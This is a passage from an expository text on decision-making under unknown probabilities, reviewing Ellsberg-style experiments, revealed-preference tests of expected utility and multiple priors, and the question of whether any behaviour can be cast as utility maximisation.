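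That result assumes expected utility, but data this rich would also distinguish a maximin agent from an expected utility maximizer. A maximin agent prefers any sure positive reward, however small, to a 99.9 percent chance of the maximum with a 0.1 percent chance of nothing. A continuous *U* can't produce this preference for every positive amount, because a small enough reward has a utility close to that of nothing. A curved utility function can match maximin on any finite list of choices, but not on all choices.

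Lazzati and Metelli leave open the harder problem of learning the rewards and the attitude to risk together. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, solve a version of it by letting the observer design the environments. Their agent has an unknown cost for each state and an unknown rule for weighting bad outcomes, such as averaging only the worst tenth of all outcomes. Under some technical conditions, any two candidate descriptions of the agent lead to different choices in some environment, and enough randomly chosen environments will identify the right one. In their simulations, well-chosen environments identified it much faster. Their proof requires a finite list of candidates that includes the true one, so the observer must already have a good idea of which costs and rules are possible.

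## Which criterion do people follow when they know no probabilities?

Many experiments use two-prize bets to avoid having to measure people's utilities first. Most of them are based on a problem that Ellsberg published in 1961.

### Ellsberg's three colours

An urn holds thirty balls. Ten are red, and the other twenty are black or white in a proportion the participant doesn't know. The participant bets on the colour of one ball drawn at random.

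| Bet | Red ball | Black ball | White ball | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Wins | Loses | Loses | ⅓ |
| Black | Loses | Wins | Loses | 0 to ⅔ |
| Not red | Loses | Wins | Wins | ⅔ |
| Not black | Wins | Loses | Wins | ⅓ to 1 |

Ellsberg predicted that most people would rather bet on "red" than on "black", and on "not red" than on "not black". No prior fits both preferences. The first requires red to be more likely than black, but the second requires the reverse, because "not red" and "not black" both win on a white ball. These preferences violate the sure-thing principle, because the two pairs of bets differ only in the result for white, which is the same for both bets within each pair.

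Later experiments have mostly confirmed the prediction. For example, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022) used a design extremely close to Ellsberg's and observed very similar choices. Results vary more in other settings. Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, note that most people preferred the unknown odds in some studies of losses, and that people avoid unknown odds more strongly when a bet with known odds is offered alongside.

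Ellsberg's pattern doesn't identify which criterion people follow, because different criteria can produce it. A Hurwicz agent who puts weight *h* on the best case values "black" at ⅔*h* and "not black" at ⅓ + ⅔*h*, so it prefers "red" to "black" and "not red" to "not black" whenever *h* is below ½. A maximin agent and a very mildly pessimistic one therefore make the same two choices.

### Varying the share of red cards

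To measure how cautious each participant was, Binmore and colleagues replaced the urn with a deck of cards and varied the share of red cards, *R*. When *R* is 0, "black" is the better bet, and when *R* is ½, "red" is at least as good. The participant is indifferent between the two at some share in between, *r₁*, and is indifferent between "not red" and "not black" at a share *r₂*.

The Hurwicz criterion links these two numbers. "Red" is worth *R*. The share of black cards lies between 0 and 1 − *R*, so "black" is worth *h*(1 − *R*). Setting the two equal at *R* = *r₁* gives

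$$h = \frac{r_1}{1-r_1}.$$

"Not red" is worth 1 − *R*. "Not black" wins with a probability between *R* and 1, so it is worth (1 − *h*)*R* + *h*. Setting these equal at *R* = *r₂* gives

$$h = \frac{1-2r_2}{1-r_2}.$$

If the same *h* governs both comparisons, we can eliminate it:

$$(3r_1-2)(3r_2-2)=1.$$

An experimenter can therefore test the criterion on one person without knowing that person's *h* in advance.

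| Criterion | *r₁* | *r₂* |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0 | ½ |
| Hurwicz, *h* = ¼ | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| Hurwicz, *h* = ½ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Maximax | ½ | 0 |
| Insufficient reason | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Expected utility, any prior | Equal to *r₂* | Equal to *r₁* |

The last row follows from the sure-thing principle. In both comparisons, an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent when red and black are equally likely. By the principle of insufficient reason, black and white are also equally likely, so all three colours must have probability ⅓.

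A computer located each switch point with three questions. The first question set *R* at ⅓, and the next two raised or lowered it depending on the answers. The answers placed *r₁* and *r₂* each in one of eight intervals between 0 and ½, and the pair in one of 64 cells on a board. Four cells meet at (⅓, ⅓), and the researchers counted all four as support for insufficient reason. Random answers would land in one of these four cells one time in sixteen.

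The researchers ran three versions, and in each of them every participant supplied four pairs of switch points.

- Version 1 took place at Harvard. Participants also faced bets on white in place of black, and the screen described the two-colour bets as "not-red wins" or "not-black wins". They earned $22 on average.
- Version 2 had 76 participants at University College London, who earned about £13 on average. The researchers changed only the wording, so that "not red" became "black and white".
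- Version 3, also in London, dropped the bets on white and repeated the remaining questions with new colours.

Version 3 dropped the bets on white to address an objection that goes back to Raiffa. In the earlier versions, a participant could choose black over red in one question and white over red in a matching one. If both questions use the same deck and are equally likely to count for money, this plan has a known chance of winning. At *R* = ⅓ that chance is ⅓, the same as for "red". A participant who noticed this could turn unknown odds into known ones, and would look like a follower of insufficient reason. Such a plan is much harder to find without the bets on white.

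Online participants, who were paid almost nothing, gave similar but noisier answers and spent just over half as long on them. The results below come from the laboratories.

### What the switch points showed

About a third of the observations fell in the four cells around (⅓, ⅓), the point predicted by insufficient reason. This was over five times the share expected from random answers, and no other theory did as well. Observations that fitted the sure-thing principle but not insufficient reason were no more common than chance would produce. Neither were observations in the regions that only a cautious Hurwicz agent, or only some other kind of cautious agent, would reach. In Versions 2 and 3, however, cautious pairs were significantly more common than chance once the researchers excluded everyone whose two switch points were roughly equal.

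The researchers also compared the distributions of *r₁* and *r₂* across participants. If everyone obeys the sure-thing principle, they should match. The data from Versions 1 and 2 are compatible with this, but the data from Version 3 reject it at the 10 percent level. The researchers had placed the interval boundaries in pairs along the Hurwicz curve, so if everyone follows the Hurwicz criterion, each with their own *h*, the distribution of *r₂* over the eight intervals should mirror that of *r₁*. The data clearly reject this in all three versions.

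Binmore and colleagues fitted a model to Versions 2 and 3 in which each participant has equal switch points but sometimes answers against their own preference. In the best fit, the switch points average 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.035. Participants answer in line with their preference 90 percent of the time when that is the cautious answer, and 80 percent when it is the bold one. A model without this bias, with 82 percent accuracy in both directions, was rejected at the 10 percent level but not at the 5 percent level, so the evidence for caution is weak. The average gap between a participant's *r₂* and *r₁* was only 0.011, whereas a Hurwicz agent with *h* = ¼ would have a gap of 0.23. Scores on a standard optimism questionnaire did not predict the gap either, although *h* is supposed to measure optimism.

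This seems to conflict with the many experiments that confirm Ellsberg's prediction, but part of the difference comes from how caution is defined. The first question in each series used Ellsberg's own proportions, so we can see how often participants made each of his choices.

| Choice with one third red | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Red" over "black" | 53% | 68% | 73% |
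| "Not red" over "not black" | 65% | 46% | 48% |

In Version 3, people's answers about red and black alone showed more caution than the usual 60 to 70 percent. But when asked about two-colour bets, the same people split almost evenly, as they would if they were indifferent and picked at random. A Hurwicz agent would be equally cautious in both cases. Binmore and colleagues tentatively suggest that people spot the unknown odds more easily in a bet on one colour.

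The researchers reject minimax regret along with maximin, arguing that the two coincide in their experiment. They do coincide if participants compare each bet with a menu on which some bet wins whatever the colour, but participants saw only two bets at a time. If the state is the unknown make-up of the deck, "red" can fall short of "black" by at most 1 − 2*R*, when no card is white, and "black" can fall short of "red" by at most *R*, when no card is black. These maximum shortfalls are equal at *R* = ⅓, and the two-colour bets give the same answer. If participants judged each pair of bets on its own in this way, the observations around (⅓, ⅓) support minimax regret as much as they support insufficient reason.

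### When caution comes from distrust

A participant may prefer "red" because they suspect the experimenter of filling the deck with white cards to save money. If the participant is right, their bet affects what is in the deck, since the experimenter would have filled it with black cards had they bet on white. The participant therefore believes they are playing against an opponent who gains what they lose, rather than choosing under ignorance, and maximin makes sense against such an opponent even for an expected-utility maximiser. An observer who overlooks the suspicion would wrongly conclude that the participant follows a cautious criterion under ignorance.

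So before the real choices, Binmore and colleagues let participants watch the experimenter count out cards from a box of red ones and a box of black or white ones, then shuffle them in a machine. A participant then turned over the third card from the top. The researchers think this openness is one reason they found so little caution. They cite an experiment in which Pulford drew attention to the possibility of deceit and found significantly more caution.

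Honest experimenters can cause a similar problem if they know the proportions and the participant doesn't. People often have good reason to avoid bets in which the other side knows more. In *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference?*, Chen removed this difference in knowledge but left the odds unknown, and participants then preferred the bet with unknown odds. If that result holds up, much of the caution in standard Ellsberg experiments is not evidence about how people choose under ignorance.

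### Prizes in unknown proportions

Ellsberg's participants knew the share of one colour and could put limits on the others. In *Min and Max induced rankings*, Vrijdags studied choices closer to total ignorance. Her participants chose between lists of prizes such as {28, 17}. Each list stood for a container of a hundred tickets, each marked with one of the listed amounts in euros. Participants knew nothing about how many tickets carried each amount. One ticket drawn at random would decide the prize.

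The first experiment had 101 participants, mostly psychology students at Ghent University, and the second had 131 students. Ten randomly selected participants would play one of their chosen lotteries for real money. Each participant saw every choice twice.

The first experiment uses three pairs of prize lists to distinguish three families of rules. Worst-outcome rules, such as maximin and leximin, compare the smallest prizes first, while best-outcome rules start with the largest. The third family, the *equal-weight average*, applies the principle of insufficient reason to the listed prizes instead of to states.

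| Choice | Averages | Worst-outcome rules | Best-outcome rules | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {6, 5} or {7, 1} | 5.5 and 4 | {6, 5} | {7, 1} | {6, 5} |
| {25, 20} or {21} | 22.5 and 21 | {21} | {25, 20} | {25, 20} |
| {29, 3} or {28, 27, 2} | 16 and 19 | {29, 3} | {29, 3} | {28, 27, 2} |

People sometimes click on the wrong list or change their minds, so Vrijdags used the repetitions to estimate how often this happened. In her model, a person has a fixed true preference in each pair but reports the opposite with probability *e*, which can differ from pair to pair. If a proportion *p* of people truly prefer the second list, the proportion who choose it both times is

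$$p(1-e)^2+(1-p)e^2,$$

because they either report a true preference correctly twice or make the same mistake twice. The proportion who switch is 2*e*(1 − *e*), whatever *p* is. In the third pair, 60 people chose {28, 27, 2} both times, 12 chose {29, 3} both times and 29 switched. The number of switches puts *e* at about 0.18, and the rest of the data then put *p* at 86.5 percent.

The model, applied to all three pairs together, estimates that 82.1 percent of participants had the equal-weight pattern as their true preferences. Only 3.8 percent had the worst-outcome pattern and 2.3 percent the best-outcome pattern.

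These results also count against the Hurwicz criterion, which Vrijdags did not set out to test. In the third pair, {29, 3} has a higher worst prize and a higher best prize, so a Hurwicz agent chooses it whatever the value of *h*, but only about 14 percent of participants truly preferred it. If utility is linear in euros, an agent with *h* between 0.2 and 0.8 chooses {6, 5}, {25, 20} and {29, 3}, and the model estimates that pattern's share at 7.9 percent. Minimax regret predicts the same pattern. In the third pair, for example, a ticket from {29, 3} can fall short of the other ticket by at most 25 euros, while a ticket from {28, 27, 2} can fall short by up to 27.

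Tests of individual axioms help explain the failure. Nearly everyone obeyed the simple dominance conditions, such as the rule that adding a prize worse than all the others makes a list worse. But most people violated the axioms that allow only the order of the prizes to matter. An estimated 92 percent preferred {15, 10} to a sure 11 euros, but a sure 24 euros to {25, 15}, though the sure amount lies between the two uncertain prizes in both cases. Most people also violated the axioms under which adding the same prize to both lists leaves the ranking unchanged. About 98 percent preferred a sure 20 to {20, 18}, but {20, 18, 1} to {20, 1}. Someone who averages the prizes would choose the same way, because adding 18 lowers the average of {20} but raises the average of {20, 1}.

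However, the second experiment contains strong evidence against the equal-weight average too. Participants chose between {40, 15} and a sure 20, and between {40, 15} and {40, 20, 15}. An estimated 89 percent preferred {40, 15} in the first choice and {40, 20, 15} in the second. The equal-weight average can't produce both preferences with any utility function, because if the average utility of 40 and 15 is higher than the utility of 20, adding 20 to the list must lower the average.

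Vrijdags suspects that some people like a more varied list as long as the worst prize gets no worse. Expected utility offers another explanation, because a participant may think that the tickets marked 20 replace tickets marked 15. If half of the tickets in each container are marked 40, and the other half in the container with the longer list are split equally between 20 and 15, then {40, 15} is worth 27.5 euros on average and {40, 20, 15} is worth 28.75. So the 82 percent in the first experiment are good evidence that people pay attention to prizes between the worst and the best, but weaker evidence that they weight all prizes equally.

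### The Bingo Blower

Hey, Lotito and Maffioletti (2008), in *The Descriptive and Predictive Adequacy of Theories of Decision Making Under Uncertainty/Ambiguity*, hid the probabilities from participants without hiding anything else. They put a Bingo Blower in the middle of the laboratory. This is a glass-sided box, about three feet high, in which a jet of air keeps table-tennis balls constantly moving. Participants could walk up to it at any time and see every ball, but they couldn't count the balls unless there were only a few. At the end, the machine blew one ball up a tube, and neither the participant nor the experimenter could control which.

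There were 48 participants in three groups.

| Group | Participants | Pink | Blue | Yellow | Could they count the balls? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 2 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| 2 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 6 | Pink only, just about |
| 3 | 16 | 8 | 20 | 12 | No |

Each lottery assigned a loss of £10, a gain of £10 or a gain of £100 to each colour. This makes 27 lotteries and 351 pairs of different lotteries. Removing the pairs in which one lottery dominates the other left 162 questions, all of which every participant answered. One question, picked at random, counted for money. Participants earned £44 on average, including a £10 participation fee.

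Hey and colleagues fitted twelve theories to each participant separately. Four were criteria for ignorance: maximin, maximax, minimax regret and Hurwicz. Three used a set of priors: maxmin expected utility, its optimistic counterpart and α-maxmin. The other five were expected utility and four variants of it: two versions of prospect theory, Choquet expected utility and decision field theory. In the first three variants, the weights on the colours need not add up like probabilities. Decision field theory keeps ordinary probabilities but assumes that people make more mistakes when the two lotteries differ more from colour to colour.

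A flexible theory can fit almost anything, so the researchers penalised each theory for the number of quantities they had to estimate. Maximin needs only an error rate, expected utility needs four quantities, and the cumulative version of prospect theory needs nine. After this correction, the original version of prospect theory and decision field theory performed best most often. Expected utility, maxmin expected utility, maximin and maximax followed, roughly level. The two theories with the most quantities to estimate, Choquet expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, did so badly that the researchers dismissed them.

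They conclude that more than 45 of the 48 participants simplified a hard problem with a simple rule. But people may choose in a complicated way, and 162 choices may be too few to justify nine estimates. The strongest evidence for simple rules comes from two participants who each made all 162 choices in line with maximax, which few theorists would have expected of anyone.

The researchers also dismissed minimax regret and the Hurwicz criterion. The Hurwicz result is partly due to the design. With three prizes and three colours, the two lotteries have the same best and worst prizes in 66 of the 162 questions. The Hurwicz criterion ranks such lotteries as equal, so it can't predict the choice. The fitted versions of maximin and maximax broke ties by looking at the next prize, as leximin does. That is why the Hurwicz criterion could do worse than maximin and maximax, even though they are special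 cases of it. A version with a similar tie-break would have been a fairer competitor.

The ranking of the theories also depends on how one scores them. When Hey and colleagues held back each participant's last ten choices, the theory that best fitted the earlier choices also best predicted the held-back ones for 30 of the 48 participants. When they held back twenty, this fell to 24. In a later, prediction-based analysis of the same data, the three theories with sets of priors did best. A theory's rank in any one analysis is therefore weak evidence about how people choose.

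Comparing the groups does little to show which criterion people follow. Maximin and maximax fit the choices very slightly better where the balls were harder to count, but so did expected utility, which the researchers had not expected. This may be because forty moving balls blur into patches of colour, whose proportions people can judge by eye. If so, the third group faced less ambiguity than the second, and none of the groups was close to total ignorance.

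### Students, small stakes and a ready-made list

Results from small groups of students can refute a claim about everyone. If people in general followed maximin, some sign of it should have appeared in Ghent and London. But we can't estimate from such groups what share of the population follows each rule. Answers differed significantly even between Version 1 and Version 2 of the card experiment, and the cause could be the new wording or the new participants. About a third of the Harvard participants were students, compared with two thirds in London, where the average age was about seven years lower.

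Small stakes make curved utility an unlikely reason for caution, because a person whose utility curves enough to matter over £10 would have to refuse absurdly good bets over larger sums, as the trader with *a* = 0.1 did. But small stakes also give people little reason to be cautious. Maximin is most attractive when the worst outcome is a disaster, and in the Blower experiment the worst outcome was going home without the £10 fee. Someone who averages in the laboratory might still guard against the worst case when choosing a medical treatment.

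The experimenters also supplied the list of possibilities. The screen named black and white side by side, and the containers came with a list of prizes. The principle of insufficient reason depends on how the possibilities are listed, but this is hard to see when everyone works from the same list. A sharper test would be to split one state into two with the same payoff, for example by dividing the black cards into two shades, and see whether choices change.

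A larger and more varied sample produced a result that none of the criteria predicts. Jabarian and Lazarus (2022), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, tested 708 people representative of the United States population, and 55 percent preferred a bet with known odds to a bet with unknown odds that always gave a larger chance of winning. For example, if an urn holds black and white balls in unknown proportions, two draws with replacement match in colour with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², where *p* is the share of black balls. This probability is never less than ½, so a bet on a match is better than a known 45 percent chance whatever the urn contains.

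Someone who refuses such a bet chooses a strictly dominated act, which every criterion considered so far rules out. Jabarian and Lazarus report that misunderstanding was not the main cause, and conclude that people dislike unknown odds in themselves, even when those odds can't leave them worse off. Nearly everyone in Ghent respected dominance, but participants there could see it by comparing two short lists of prizes.

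## Does expected utility fit people's choices under uncertainty?

Most of the experiments described so far compared a few criteria or fitted specific formulas to people's choices. A formula may fit badly because it assumes the wrong utility curve. Economists can avoid this problem by testing whether *any* utility function would produce the choices. They make the test demanding by having each person choose from many budgets.

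### Buying tokens for dry and wet days

Suppose the trader has 12 coins to spend on two kinds of token. A dry token costs 1 coin and pays 1 if tomorrow is dry, while a wet token costs 2 coins and pays 1 if tomorrow is wet. The trader can buy fractions of a token. If utility equals the amount the tokens pay out, the criteria lead to different purchases.

| Criterion | Dry tokens | Wet tokens |
|---|---|---|
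| Maximin | 4 | 4 |
| Insufficient reason | 12 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 8 | 2 |
| Hurwicz, *h* below ⅓ | 4 | 4 |
| Hurwicz, *h* above ⅓ | 12 | 0 |

Under minimax regret, the trader compares each purchase with the best one for that weather, which pays 12 on a dry day and 6 on a wet day. Buying 8 and 2 pays 4 less than that on either day.

If the observer doesn't know the utilities, expected utility can produce the same choices as some of these criteria. An extremely risk-averse trader buys equal numbers of each token, as under maximin. A trader who assigns equal probabilities and has utility √*x* buys 8 and 2, as under minimax regret. These two rules match at all prices, because both make the trader buy four times as many of a token that costs half as much, nine times as many of one that costs a third as much, and so on. They no longer match with three kinds of token, which is one reason to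 prefer experiments with three.

### Afriat's theorem and the efficiency index

Suppose the trader spends 12 coins on each of two occasions, at different prices.

| Occasion | Price of a dry token | Price of a wet token | Purchase | Cost of the other occasion's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 dry, 5 wet | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 dry, 2 wet | 9 |

On the first occasion, the trader bought 2 dry tokens and 5 wet ones, but could have bought 5 dry and 2 wet and kept 3 coins. The choice reveals a strict preference for the combination bought. The second purchase reveals the opposite preference in the same way. No utility function that increases with the number of tokens can produce both purchases.

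The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) rules out contradictions of this kind. One purchase is revealed preferred to another if the agent could have afforded the other, and strictly so if the other would have left money over. Under GARP, no chain of revealed preferences can return to its starting point if it contains a strict preference. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of budget choices satisfies GARP if and only if it is consistent with maximising some continuous, increasing utility function.

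GARP doesn't use probabilities. Maximin, insufficient reason and the Hurwicz criterion all satisfy it, because each gives every combination of tokens one fixed value. Satisfying GARP therefore shows that a person's choices fit a consistent ranking, but not which criterion produced the ranking.

Few people are consistent over dozens of budgets, so researchers also measure how serious the contradictions are. Afriat's *critical cost-efficiency index* is the largest share of every budget that the researcher can count without finding a contradiction. If we count only 75 percent of the trader's 12 coins, the rejected purchase costs all 9 that remain, so the contradiction disappears. The index is 0.75, and the trader has wasted up to a quarter of each budget.

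### Testing expected utility itself

Echenique (2019), in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*, explains the reasoning behind stricter tests. An expected-utility maximiser who buys both tokens must get the same expected utility from the last coin spent on each. If *π* stands for the probabilities and *u′* for the utility of a little extra, this means

$$\frac{\pi_{dry}\,u'(x_{dry})}{\pi_{wet}\,u'(x_{wet})} = \frac{p_{dry}}{p_{wet}}.$$

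Suppose the trader buys 4 dry tokens and 2 wet ones at prices of 1 and 2, then buys 5 and 1 at prices of 4 and 5. The left side must equal ½ for the first purchase and ⅘ for the second. But if extra tokens add less and less utility, *u′*(5) is no larger than *u′*(4) and *u′*(1) is no smaller than *u′*(2), so the left side can't rise. Changing the prior doesn't remove the contradiction, because it multiplies the left side by the same number for both purchases. The purchases still satisfy GARP, because the trader could have afforded the second combination on the first occasion but couldn't have afforded the first combination on the second.

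This argument assumes that the trader is risk-averse. Polisson, Quah and Renou later developed a test that doesn't require this. The two purchases pass it, because a utility function that rises steeply just before 1, 2, 4 and 5 tokens, and is almost flat in between, would make both optimal. Whether someone's choices fit expected utility can therefore depend on which utility functions the researcher allows.

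### Three tokens, one with known odds

Dembo and colleagues applied tests of this kind to an experiment that David Ahn and three other economists published in 2014. Each of the 154 participants divided 50 budgets among three kinds of token. One kind paid off with a known probability of ⅓. The probabilities of the other two added up to ⅔, but participants didn't know how it was split between them. Token prices varied at random, and participants were paid based on one randomly chosen round.

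Some pairs of purchases in this experiment are incompatible with any single prior. The table shows an example with illustrative prices and quantities.

| Budget | Prices of tokens 1, 2 and 3 | Tokens bought |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 2 |
| Second | 5, 3, 2 | 2, 6, 4 |

Only token 2 has known odds. In the first budget, the participant buys 6 of token 2 and 4 of token 1, which is cheaper. Swapping those quantities would save 2 coins, and it would be at least as good if state 1 had a probability of at least ⅓. The participant must therefore think state 1's probability is below ⅓. By the same reasoning, the second purchase implies that they think state 3's probability is also below ⅓. But the two probabilities must add up to ⅔, so no prior fits both purchases, whatever the utility function.

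Yet the purchases satisfy GARP, because each was too expensive at the other's prices. They also fit maxmin expected utility if, for example, the participant considers any probability from 0.2 to 0.47 possible for each unknown state and gets slightly less utility from each extra token. In the first budget, the worst case makes state 3 likely, because the participant holds least of token 3. In the second, it makes state 1 likely.

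Dembo and colleagues calculated an efficiency index for each of four increasingly strict requirements. The second requires a participant's ranking to treat the two unknown states alike and to respect the known odds, so that getting the larger of two amounts with probability ⅔ is better than with probability ⅓. The rankings that meet this requirement form the *multiple-prior class*, which contains maxmin, α-maxmin and the smooth model, as long as they treat the unknown states alike. The third requires the ranking to respect dominance when all three states are equally likely, and the fourth requires expected utility with those probabilities.

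| The choices must fit | Perfect scores, out of 154 | Scores above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Some increasing utility function | 20 | More than 75% |
| Some ranking in the multiple-prior class | 1 | 68.2% |
| Some ranking based on equal probabilities | 0 | 44.8% |
| Expected utility with equal probabilities | 0 | 28.6% |

On average, equal probabilities fit people's choices about as well as any other single prior, so they don't explain the low scores in the last row.

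Missing probabilities don't seem to be the main cause either. Dembo and colleagues compared the results with an otherwise identical experiment in which 168 people knew that every state had probability ⅓. The distributions of expected-utility scores did not differ significantly. A test of this size could miss a small difference, but people clearly depart from expected utility even when they know the probabilities.

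The 68.2 percent is an upper limit for the multiple-prior class, and any single model in the class may score lower. A class also can't score lower than a narrower one it contains, so some of the advantage of multiple priors is automatic. To check how much, Dembo and colleagues simulated participants who chose at random, subject to reaching a given score for equal probabilities. Allowing multiple priors improved the fit more for real participants than for simulated ones with similar scores. This suggests that many of the real participants' departures were responses to ambiguity rather than random errors.

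The researchers also tested α-maxmin on its own, assuming that participants considered every prior the instructions allowed. It scored above 0.9 for 39.6 percent of participants. The best-fitting α was usually between 0.45 and 0.65. An α of ½ gives expected utility with equal probabilities. When α was close to 1, which is maxmin over all those priors, the average score fell to about 0.65 or less. Extreme caution therefore describes most participants poorly. But as with the trader's bets, an α of 0.6 fits equally well with someone who always assumes the worst case but considers only probabilities from 0.27 to 0.40.

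People differed widely in ways the averages don't show. One participant bought nearly equal numbers of the two unknown tokens but a different number of the known one. This person's choices scored 0.66 for expected utility and 0.85 for α-maxmin. Another participant bought nearly equal numbers of all three tokens and scored 0.965 for expected utility. Maximin would lead to the same purchases, so even a near-perfect score for expected utility doesn't show that someone uses probabilities.

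### A bag of chips and a share price

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, found less support for multiple priors. They tested 127 students in a laboratory and a broad sample of American adults online. Of the 764 adults who finished, they analysed only the 501 who had used a desktop or laptop, because the task was hard to follow on a small screen.

In one laboratory task, the states were the possible colours of a chip drawn from a bag. Participants knew that the bag held 30 red, yellow and blue chips, but not how many of each. In another task, which the online participants also did, the states were a rise, a fall or little change in a simulated share price, and participants saw a chart of its past movements. In each task, participants divided each of 20 budgets between two accounts. For half of the budgets, one account paid in the first state and the other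 paid in the remaining two. For the other half, one account paid in the first two states and the other paid in the third. A person with a single prior had to use it consistently in both halves.

| Test | Online participants who passed |
|---|---|
| GARP | 44.3% |
| A necessary condition for choosing by any single prior | 39.5% |
| Expected utility, risk-averse | 1.8% |
| Maxmin expected utility, risk-averse | 2.0% |

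Most of the students satisfied GARP, but fewer than 10 percent passed the test of expected utility in the chip task, and none did in the share-price task. Maxmin did no better among the students. Across both samples, only one person's choices fit maxmin but not expected utility.

Small mistakes don't explain the failures. Echenique and colleagues calculated how badly a participant would have to misjudge prices for the choices to fit expected utility. For the average online participant, the error in relative prices would have to be about 2.6 times as large on one budget as on another. Allowing maxmin reduced this ratio only slightly. Most participants bought less of something when its relative price rose, as expected utility with risk aversion predicts, but not consistently enough to fit the theory.

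Hey and Pace had earlier asked people to divide money between colours in a Bingo Blower. Chambers, Echenique and Saito ran similar tests on that data in 2016, and Echenique and colleagues describe the results as consistent with their own. But for more than two states, the tests of maxmin by Chambers and colleagues assume that participants are risk-neutral, so someone who follows maxmin but dislikes risk may fail them.

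### Why multiple priors helped in only one experiment

The two experiments gave similar results on exact fits. Nobody in Ahn's experiment fitted expected utility perfectly, and only one participant fitted the multiple-prior class. Multiple priors improve the fit there only when the researchers allow some inconsistency, and most of the improvement comes from a class much wider than maxmin, one that includes people who are optimistic about unknown odds as well as the pessimists maxmin allows. Echenique and colleagues also required risk aversion, so someone who liked to gamble on one account could fail both of their theories.

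The experiments' designs may also matter. Ahn's participants could always buy a token with known odds, but in the other experiment both accounts depended on unknown odds. Binmore and colleagues noted that people avoid unknown odds more strongly when a bet with known odds is available. If so, Ahn's experiment was more likely to reveal such avoidance. An experiment that varied only whether a bet with known odds was available would test this.

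Ahn's participants faced partial ignorance, because they knew one probability and the sum of the other two. The share-price chart also gave some information. Only the bag of chips came close to total ignorance, and expected utility failed there too. The percentages from Ahn's experiment may not apply to people who know nothing about the odds, but the methods do. GARP can be tested without probabilities, and the swapping argument works when nothing is known about the probabilities of two states. Suppose someone buys more dry tokens than wet ones when dry tokens cost more, but more wet tokens when wet tokens cost more. Expected utility can explain each purchase only if the person thinks the weather that token pays on is more likely, so no prior fits both.

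### People who don't rank the options

All these tests assume that people can rank any two purchases. In theory, an agent may be unable to compare two acts, and may still not prefer one after it is slightly improved. Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, looked for this pattern.

Participants first picked a winning colour, red or black, and then made 21 choices between two urns of 100 balls. Urn B held red and black balls in unknown proportions that never changed. The number of red balls in Urn A was known, and fell from 100 to 0 in steps of five. Drawing the winning colour paid €15. Participants could also say they were indifferent, in which case a fair random device chose the urn.

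Expected utility, maxmin and α-maxmin each give Urn B a single value, which equals the value of Urn A at one known probability of winning. Adding five winning balls makes Urn A strictly better, so a participant who follows any of these rules should be indifferent at most once. About half of the participants chose the indifference option more than once.

When Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure payment, hardly anyone chose indifference more than once. This counts against attributing repeated indifference to carelessness, an inability to notice a change of five balls, or a general taste for leaving decisions to chance. Many participants still chose indifference repeatedly when the prize for Urn B was higher. Cettolin and Riedl conclude that these people had several priors in mind and could not rank the urns when the priors implied different rankings.

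The contradictions in Ahn's experiment may have a similar source. Every participant who violated GARP made at least one pair of purchases that contradicted each other directly, not only through longer chains. Dembo and colleagues read such pairs as a sign of incomplete preferences, although mistakes would also produce them.

Minimax regret could also explain the repeated indifference. Suppose Urn A wins with probability *p*, and Urn B could win with any probability from 0 to 1. Urn A can fall short of the better urn by at most 1 − *p*, and Urn B by at most *p*. A fair toss between them can fall short by at most half of the larger of these amounts. The toss therefore has the smallest maximum regret whenever *p* is between ⅓ and ⅔, which covers seven of the 21 choices. Replacing Urn B with a sure payment removes the unknown probability and the toss's advantage, which matches the experiment.

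Cettolin and Riedl report that regret aversion does not account for their results, but an agent can follow minimax regret without being prone to feeling regret. Minimax regret ranks Urn A above Urn B when *p* is above ½ and below it when *p* is below ½. Adding the toss as an option doesn't change that order, but the toss ranks above both urns when *p* is near ½. To distinguish minimax regret from an inability to rank the urns, an experimenter could remove the indifference option and let participants pay a small amount to postpone the choice. A follower of minimax regret would choose an urn, whereas someone who can't rank the urns might pay to wait.

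## Can any behaviour be described as maximising expected utility?

Hardly anyone in the budget experiments passed the exact tests of expected utility. Participants could fail because economists let utility depend only on the money a person received. If utility may depend on anything at all, every participant's choices fit some utility function.

### A utility function for every agent

A *history* is the full sequence of an agent's observations and actions, and a *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action after each history. In *Learning what to value*, Dewey (2011) takes any agent with a deterministic policy and assigns utility 1 to every history in which the agent follows its policy at every step, and 0 to all others. Following the policy then guarantees a utility of 1, while any departure from it gives 0, so the agent maximises expected utility.

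Suppose the trader throws 4 coins into the harbour every morning. Dewey's function gives utility 1 to the histories in which the coins go into the water. The prior makes no difference, because the trader gets utility 1 whatever the weather. Throwing coins away is strictly dominated if utility depends on coins, but it is optimal under this function. This closely resembles one of Armstrong and Mindermann's artificial pairs, in which the reward is 1 for whatever the agent does. Acting at random is also optimal if every history has utility 0, because all policies then tie.

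The observer must already know the policy to write down Dewey's function. After a hundred mornings, two such functions can both fit every choice so far, though one gives utility 1 to histories in which the trader throws the coins again the next morning and the other gives it to histories in which the trader keeps them. No observation could refute the claim that the trader maximises *some* such function, so the claim can't be used to predict the next choice.

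### Restrictions that give the claim content

The observer can let utility depend only on outcomes, such as the coins and goods the trader ends up with. Suppose the trader pays a coin to swap newspapers for ice cream, then pays another to swap back, ending up with the original newspapers and two fewer coins. If more coins are always better, no utility function over final holdings fits both swaps. Dewey's function does, because it assigns utility to whole histories.

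Whether this restriction is reasonable depends on the goal. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) contrast chess, where only the final result matters, with gymnastics, where it matters how the task is performed.

Another restriction is that the agent must have the same utilities and prior in every problem. Without it, even the agent who took a sure 0.4 on both Monday and Tuesday would count as maximising expected utility.

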